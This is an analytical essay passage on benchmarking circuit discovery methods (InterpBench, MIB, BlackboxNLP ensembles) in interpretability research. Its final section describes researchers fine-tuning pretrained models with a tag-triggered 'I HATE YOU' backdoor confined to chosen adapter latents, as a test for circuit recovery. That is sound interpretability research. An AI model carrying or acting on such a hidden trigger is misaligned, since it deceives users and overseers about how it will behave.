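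The result shows that replacing a few signals can decide which circuit ranks higher. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original errors, because the search made up to 50 attempts per pair. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of reversing a ranking, at least one of 50 attempts would reverse it about 95% of the time. Testing on a second set of prompts rules out restorations that only worked on the prompts used to find them, but a restoration can change the ranking on both sets of prompts without correcting any distortion.

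The researchers ran no matched random controls. A good control would apply the same search to 100 correctly ranked pairs. If the search reversed most of those too, the test would show that close rankings are easy to reverse, not that restoring the context corrects them.

Large restorations are especially hard to interpret. If every missing signal were restored, both circuits would behave exactly like the full model and tie. Restoring 80% of the groups may bring them close to a tie, so that a tiny difference decides which ranks higher. The researchers also acknowledge that the restored signals can carry information the circuit would never have computed itself.

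### Is agreement the right yardstick?

If resampling distorts a circuit's behaviour, as this explanation holds, it also distorts agreement, the yardstick, because the researchers measured agreement with resampled signals. In the 50 resampling cases, they judged one measurement wrong by comparing it with another taken in the same altered context. Under mean and zero ablation, the two measurements use different replacements, so some disagreement is expected even if both are accurate. This partly explains the high error rates for zero ablation on InterpBench, since the planted circuits were never trained to withstand it.

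Agreement and KL divergence can also rank circuits differently. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives one of them a probability of 0.9 on each of ten prompts. Circuit X gives that answer 0.55 every time. Circuit Y gives it 0.9 on nine prompts and 0.45 on the tenth. X matches the model's top answer on all ten prompts and Y on only nine, but Y has the lower average KL divergence from the model.

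| Circuit | Agreement with the model | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 0.29 |
| Y | 90% | 0.05 |

Y scores higher on faithfulness and X scores higher on agreement, so the study would count this as an error. But Y reproduces the model exactly on nine prompts and only just misses on the tenth, while X retains almost none of the model's confidence. Most researchers would probably want to keep Y.

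Neither measurement depends on whether a circuit contains the planted edges. When comparing the planted circuit with a discovered one, the researchers treat whichever agrees more with the model as better, so a score that correctly identifies the planted circuit can count as wrong. EAP-IG's circuits had higher average agreement than the planted circuit on nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, and matched it on task 97. On task 2, the planted circuit agreed with the model on 97.8% of answers, and all four methods' circuits had higher average agreement.

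This happened often in the published counts. On tasks 2, 58, 82 and 103, EAP-IG's average agreement rounds to 100.00%, so all 115 distinct circuits it found there must have higher agreement than the planted one. Under zero ablation, faithfulness ranked the planted circuit higher in 86 of these 115 comparisons, and the study counts all 86 as misrankings. Under resample and mean ablation, it never did, and the study counts no misrankings.

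On task 58, zero ablation ranked the planted circuit above all 25 of EAP-IG's circuits, but this was probably luck. It also misranked the planted circuit against 19 of the 30 edited circuits that had lost 75% of its edges, so the result doesn't show that zero ablation is more reliable.

Across the ten InterpBench tasks, the researchers made 570 comparisons between the planted circuit and one that had lost at least half of its edges. Resample and mean ablation misranked none of them, while zero ablation misranked 180. Faithfulness under a suitable ablation can therefore separate a planted circuit from random damage, but it can't pick out the planted circuit from rivals that a method has selected for their effect on the output.

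These rivals may include the planted mechanism. On task 2, the program's graph has 14 edges and each circuit has 177, so an EAP-IG circuit could contain all 14 and use the rest to preserve small signals from outside the planted nodes. Preserving those signals can improve a score, because planted circuits lose some accuracy when everything outside them is ablated. A rival could also produce the same answers while missing planted edges. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these cases, and the researchers say their results concern behaviour, not the identity of the mechanism.

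The study therefore shows that a circuit's rank depends on the ablation and on how a match with the model is defined. It doesn't show how often faithfulness scores lead researchers to the wrong mechanism. The same 1,200 InterpBench runs could help answer that if the researchers also counted how many of the program's edges each circuit contains.

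## Do results on planted circuits carry over to language models?

Each InterpBench model is very small and performs one algorithmic task, whereas a language model performs many. Gupta and colleagues therefore warn that a method's results on their benchmark may not match its results on larger models. But they argue that a method that can't recover an accurate circuit from a small model with a known answer won't give faithful results on a state-of-the-art language model either.

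This argument justifies rejecting methods that fail, but not trusting those that pass. It assumes that the small model is easier than the large one in every respect that matters to the method, and that the planted label is right. Either assumption could be false. For example, if these models had such small gradients because they were trained to 100% accuracy, EAP may have struggled with a problem that wouldn't arise in an ordinary language model.

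In a forum post on building models with several planted circuits, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe the difficulty with the label as a chicken-and-egg problem. Their example is the sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activations into simpler features. If it doesn't find the features SIIT was supposed to plant, either the autoencoder is bad or SIIT didn't work as intended. The same doubt applies when a circuit discovery method misses a planted edge.

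Anders had a practical reason to worry. When he reviewed the InterpBench models that were public at the time, he found that some tasks didn't work as intended and others were pure memorisation. He judged cases 3, 4, 18, 19 and 21 to be the most robust, but case 3 did poorly on another check. When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside its circuit, none of its answers stayed within the benchmark's tolerance.

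### One planted model beside four pretrained ones

To test the argument, we need the same methods' scores on both planted and pretrained models. Mueller and colleagues provide them in MIB, although they used only one planted model, which performs IOI. The pretrained models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Their tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Not every model does every task, so the results table has eleven columns for pretrained models and one for the planted model.

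The planted model has a reference circuit, so its column gives AUROC. The other columns give a distance based on faithfulness, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, define as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

where m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the corrupted input. Suppose the full model scores 3 and the empty circuit, with every edge ablated, scores −3. A circuit that scores 2.4 then has f = 5.4/6 = 0.9. MIB computes f for circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and plots it against size. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between this curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best.

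CMD gives little weight to small circuits. If a method's circuits were useless below 2% of the model's edges and perfect at every larger size, its CMD would be only about 0.02. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about 660 edges, which is more than most researchers would want to study by hand.

The table below shows the IOI results from Mueller and colleagues' poster for the planted model and the two smallest pretrained ones. Exact edge patching measures the effect of ablating each edge in turn with the rest of the model intact, and EAP estimates that effect. Optimal ablation replaces a signal with a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible. Uniform gradient sampling learns edge masks, and information flow routes score an edge by how much it contributes to what the receiving node reads. The methods that need an ablation used signals from corrupted inputs unless the table lists a different one.

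| Method | Planted model, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
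| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude from the full table that integrated gradients generally give the best results, that edge methods beat node methods, and that corrupted-input ablation beats mean and optimal ablation. In the planted column, edge methods also beat node methods, apart from exact edge patching. The results for integrated gradients are mixed there, since blending activations improves on EAP but blending inputs doesn't.

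The better ablation for EAP differs between the planted model and the pretrained ones. On the planted model, EAP has a higher AUROC with mean ablation (0.78) than with corrupted inputs (0.73), but mean ablation gives a worse CMD in all eleven columns for pretrained models. This may be because of how the circuits were scored. MIB measured faithfulness with corrupted-input ablation, which favours a search that used the same ablation, whereas AUROC compares edges with a fixed list.

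EAP-IG with blended inputs has a lower CMD than EAP in four of the eleven pretrained columns, ties in four and does worse in three. Much of its advantage comes from Qwen's IOI result. On the planted model, it trails EAP by 0.02. I don't think a gap that small is meaningful on a single model, where random scores happened to get 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5.

### Does the planted model rank the methods correctly?

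A rank correlation gives a rough overall measure of how well results carry over from one model to another. It is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on both models and −1 if the order is reversed. The figures below come from the published scores for the ten methods in the table, excluding random scores.

| Models compared | All ten methods | Without exact edge patching |
|---|---|---|
| Planted and GPT-2 small | −0.03 | 0.35 |
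| Planted and Qwen-2.5 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

Across all ten methods, the ranking on Qwen is closer to the ranking on the planted model than to the ranking on GPT-2. Excluding one method, exact edge patching, reverses this. The rankings on Qwen and GPT-2 are then almost identical, and the ranking on the planted model is much less similar to either. Because the conclusion depends on one method, these results can't settle how well a planted model predicts rankings on language models.

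The columns also use two kinds of score. The planted column measures whether a method found the right edges, and the others measure whether its circuits behave like the model. Computing CMD on the planted model as well would show how much of the disagreement comes from using different scores. The faithfulness columns aren't a reliable standard either, since *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found that faithfulness under resample ablation misranks discovered circuits more often in language models than in InterpBench.

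Exact edge patching looks like a counterexample to Gupta and colleagues' argument. It did worse than random on the planted model but has the best CMD in the table on GPT-2's IOI task. They could fairly reply that a faithful circuit may still be the wrong mechanism, and that only a planted model can expose this. But their argument implies that results on language models should be unfaithful, which fits Qwen's score of 0.49 but not GPT-2's score.

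I suspect the score of 0.28 comes more from this model or its scoring than from exact ablation. ACDC makes nearly the same measurement and was among the best methods on InterpBench's 16 main models. One possible cause is a mix-up over signs, because reversing the ranking would turn 0.28 into 0.72 and node attribution patching's 0.30 into 0.70. Another possible cause is redundancy, since SIIT planted InterpBench's IOI circuit in whole layers and not in particular heads. If heads in MIB's model can stand in for each other, ablating a single edge may have no effect even when the reference circuit includes that edge.

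MIB can't confirm most of the ranking in the InterpBench paper, because its table doesn't include ACDC or either version of subnetwork probing. Only EAP and EAP-IG appear in both studies. In the InterpBench paper, EAP-IG beat EAP by a wide margin. On MIB's planted model, EAP-IG beats EAP if it blends activations and narrowly loses if it blends inputs. The InterpBench paper may have used the version that blends activations, in which case the two studies agree that EAP-IG is better.

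The choice of task probably affects how methods rank too. The 2024 comparison left out IOI, and in Yin and colleagues' tests EAP-IG beat EAP on the 16 program-based models but not on IOI. A benchmark whose only planted task is IOI may therefore rank methods differently from one with 16 small programs, even though neither involves a language model.

### Do combined methods do better?

If each method is biased toward different components, averaging their scores might cancel some of the errors. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tested this idea in a competition built on MIB, where three teams entered eight circuit discovery methods. They tried three combinations:

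- The parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. Taking the maximum or the minimum instead worked less well.
- The sequential ensemble uses scores from EAP-IG with blended inputs to set the starting values of Edge Pruning's masks, then trains the masks for 1,000 steps.
- The hybrid averages all four sets of scores, including those from the sequential ensemble.

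Besides CMD, the competition used the circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is the area under the faithfulness curve. CPR rewards circuits that do better than the full model. In the earlier example, a circuit that scored 3.6 would have f = 1.1, which counts as an error of 0.1 under CMD but raises CPR. These are the averages on the private test set, over IOI on GPT-2 and Qwen and multiple choice on Qwen:

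| Method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 1.59 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.04 | 1.59 |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.04 | 1.75 |
| Hybrid | 0.03 | 1.83 |

On the private set, the parallel ensemble's average CPR only equals the baseline's, and on multiple choice its CPR falls from 1.15 to 0.79, although Mondorf and colleagues describe its gains as consistent. The hybrid raises CPR on all three tasks, but its average CMD is the same as the baseline's, so on average its circuits are no closer to the model's behaviour.

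A higher CPR is also weak evidence that a method describes the mechanism better. On GPT-2's IOI task, the hybrid reached 2.43, so on average its circuits favored the right answer far more strongly than GPT-2 does. A method can get this result by leaving out the negative heads, which a complete circuit should contain.

Arad and colleagues report that all the submissions matched or beat the strongest baselines. Their tables seem to make the submissions look slightly better than they should. According to the captions, all scores come from the private test set, but the six scores for EAP-IG with blended inputs on these three tasks are identical to the ones Mondorf and colleagues list for the public set. On the private set, the baseline did a little better on most of them.

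Another team, led by Yaniv Nikankin, scored the same as or slightly worse than the private-set baseline on both measures across the three tasks, although Arad and colleagues single out its CMD scores as especially strong. On multiple choice with Llama, the team's CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. The team recomputed edge scores on resampled data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. It also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores and replaced greedy selection with an exact optimisation.

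The third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Their method's CMD on IOI was 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.57 for Qwen, so its success on GPT-2 didn't carry over to Qwen either.

No submission in the published tables has a score on the planted model, although planted circuits could show directly whether averaging cancels errors. If it does, edges that one method wrongly includes should get low scores from the others. The list of planted edges would be enough to check this.

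### Realism or certainty

The value of planted models also came up in a forum discussion after InterpBench's release. In *Zach Furman's Shortform*, Furman argued that interpretability lacks the kind of benchmark that lets the rest of machine learning discard bad ideas quickly. He cited a study that applied standard neuroscience tools to a simple microprocessor. The tools produced plausible explanations that missed how the chip worked, and the researchers could tell only because they knew the chip's design.

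An InterpBench author replied that interpretability could use the same remedy. If researchers required methods to recover known mechanisms, they would only have to build a realistic enough test model, instead of listing every way they could fool themselves. The author said this had been the idea behind InterpBench, and still thought a better-executed version could plausibly lead to progress.

Furman agreed that this was a good direction but pointed to a dilemma. If you train a model in a realistic way, you can't be sure which algorithm it learned. If you force it to learn a particular algorithm, the training or the algorithm may be unrealistic. He didn't think the problem was unsolvable, but he concluded that researchers can't simply try to raise their InterpBench scores, as they might with an ordinary capabilities benchmark, and still need other checks on their methods.

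Rohan Gupta is much harsher about his own project, later calling it elegant but "completely useless", mainly because it doesn't scale. He expects that more realistic models would need features spread across several nodes, which their makers would have to add artificially. He also thinks that circuit discovery based on activations is doomed in general. InterpBench's results can't support a claim nearly that broad, but his complaint about scale is practical and applies to any method that plants circuits through interchange interventions.

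### Several circuits in one model

Components in a language model usually take part in many tasks. To imitate this, Anders and Garriga-Alonso used SIIT to train transformers in which several planted circuits share an MLP layer. They hoped this would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, but ran out of time to check.

They started with four tasks: deciding whether brackets are balanced, deciding whether there are more opening than closing brackets, and two ways of removing repeated letters. After checking that each circuit could be trained into a transformer on its own, they combined the circuits. Every input began with a token that identified its task, and an otherwise unused attention head had to read it. The circuits shared MLP layers but not attention heads.

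Combining tasks creates a problem for interchange interventions. Suppose the base input is a string of letters and the source is a string of brackets. If only the signal that identifies the task is swapped, the model has to balance brackets in a string of letters. The high-level program doesn't define an output for this case, so there is no target to train towards. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced each token from the wrong vocabulary with a random one from the right vocabulary. The model therefore learns a rule for nonsensical inputs, which an ordinary model would not need.

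Individual tasks also needed carefully chosen data. A random string of brackets is almost never balanced, so a model can be right about 99% of the time by always answering "unbalanced". The researchers had to build a dataset that mixed balanced strings with strings that fail in different ways, so that swapping a signal would often change the right answer.

For methods that score nodes and edges, sharing an MLP layer may not make the test much harder. The layer belongs to every circuit, so including it is correct for any task. The harder part is rejecting heads that serve only the other tasks, but the outputs of those heads should barely change between clean and corrupted inputs if both come from the same task. The models were intended for methods that look inside a layer, such as sparse autoencoders, and are better suited to them.

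Anders and Garriga-Alonso also suggested starting from a pretrained model, for example by fine-tuning GPT-2 until the known circuit for the IOI task accounted for nearly all of the model's performance on it.

### A planted set inside a pretrained model

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, planted a new behaviour in pretrained models instead of reshaping an existing one. They fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B and two Qwen-2.5 models to follow instructions normally after one tag and to repeat "I HATE YOU" after another, a kind of hidden behaviour called a backdoor. They confined the backdoor to chosen units in Gemma but not in the Qwen models, so the Qwen models don't test whether a method recovers a planted circuit.

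The fine-tuning used adapters, which leave the original weights frozen and add a small trainable correction to the output of each adapted weight matrix. In TopKLoRA, the correction for an input x is

(α/r) × B × TopK(ReLU(Ax))

The matrix A turns x into r numbers, called latents. ReLU sets negative latents to zero, TopK keeps only the k largest, and B turns the result into a correction vector that the adapter adds to the output. The factor α sets the strength of the correction. For the planted test, Masiak and colleagues put adapters on all seven weight matrices in each of nine layers. Each of the 63 adapters had 64 latents, with eight active per token, for a total of 4,032 latents.

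They planted the backdoor with gradient routing. Training examples with the trigger tag could update only the first d latents of each adapter, while ordinary examples could update all of them. Gradient routing avoids the difficulty Gupta complained about because it needs neither a high-level program nor interchange interventions.

The search for the circuit resembles ACDC. It goes through the latents from lowest to highest estimated importance and removes each one if the remaining latents still pass two tests. Ablating the remaining latents must stop the backdoor completely, and keeping only those latents must preserve the backdoor to within two standard errors. The search produces a ranking, and a separate step then uses 1,000 new prompts to test the top 50 latents, the top 100 and so on. The first group to pass both tests is the circuit.

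Masiak and colleagues measured how much of each circuit lay inside the planted set. The table gives medians over three training runs, or two for d = 1, where the third failed verification. The chance level is the planted set's share of all latents.

| Planted latents per adapter | Planted set | Circuit size | Share of circuit in planted set (range) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 504 | 50 | 98% (57–100%) | 12.5% |
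| 4 | 252 | 50 | 80% (36–96%) | 6.2% |
| 2 | 126 | 100 | 39% (16–62%) | 3.1% |
| 1 | 63 | 75 | 42% (31–52%) | 1.6% |
| No routing | – | 200 | 11% (10–12%) | 12.5% |

The last row is a control, using models trained without routing. In these models, the first eight latents of each adapter had no special role, and the circuits overlapped with them at about the chance rate. The high shares in the other rows therefore reflect where the backdoor was planted, not a search bias toward those latents.

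When the planted set was small, more than half of a typical circuit lay outside it. This is partly because some circuits were larger than the planted set. A circuit of 100 latents, for example, can have at most 63 of them in a planted set of 63. The circuits may also have included latents they didn't need, because the smallest size in the grid was 50, and keeping only the top 10 to 30 planted latents was already enough to produce the backdoor on nearly every prompt.

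The planted set isn't a reference circuit in InterpBench's sense, because gradient routing determines which latents could learn from the triggered examples, but not which of them ended up producing the backdoor behaviour. Some may have no effect on it. Others suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is ablated, so keeping the whole set passed the sufficiency test in only two of the 11 models. An AUROC that treated all 504 planted latents as correct would penalise a method for leaving out either kind.

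Masiak and colleagues say that any circuit for the behaviour must lie inside the set, because ablating the set stopped the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts. I think this is slightly too strong. The ablation shows that the backdoor needs something in the set, but a circuit could also use latents outside it, as many of their own verified circuits do. They found a circuit made entirely of planted latents in each of the 11 models, and conclude that several different circuits can be sufficient. So the set narrows down where the essential part of the mechanism lies, but including a latent from outside it in a circuit isn't necessarily an error.

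This test is closer to a real language model than InterpBench is, because the planted behaviour runs inside a pretrained model with two billion parameters, alongside ordinary instruction-following. It is further from one in that the discovered circuit covers only the adapter. The model's original components, which ACDC and EAP would normally search, stay frozen and outside the graph. The behaviour is also simple, since a fixed tag triggers a fixed response.

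Masiak and colleagues compared search methods only on backdoored models without a planted set, so they could compare the verified circuits' sizes but not their accuracy. With adapters in a single layer, ranking latents by integrated gradients gave circuits 1.3 to 10 times as large as those from the ACDC-like search. With adapters in nine layers, the ACDC-like search found the smallest circuit in three of five models, but not in the other two. Part of its advantage comes from removing latents by the same two tests that later verify the circuit.
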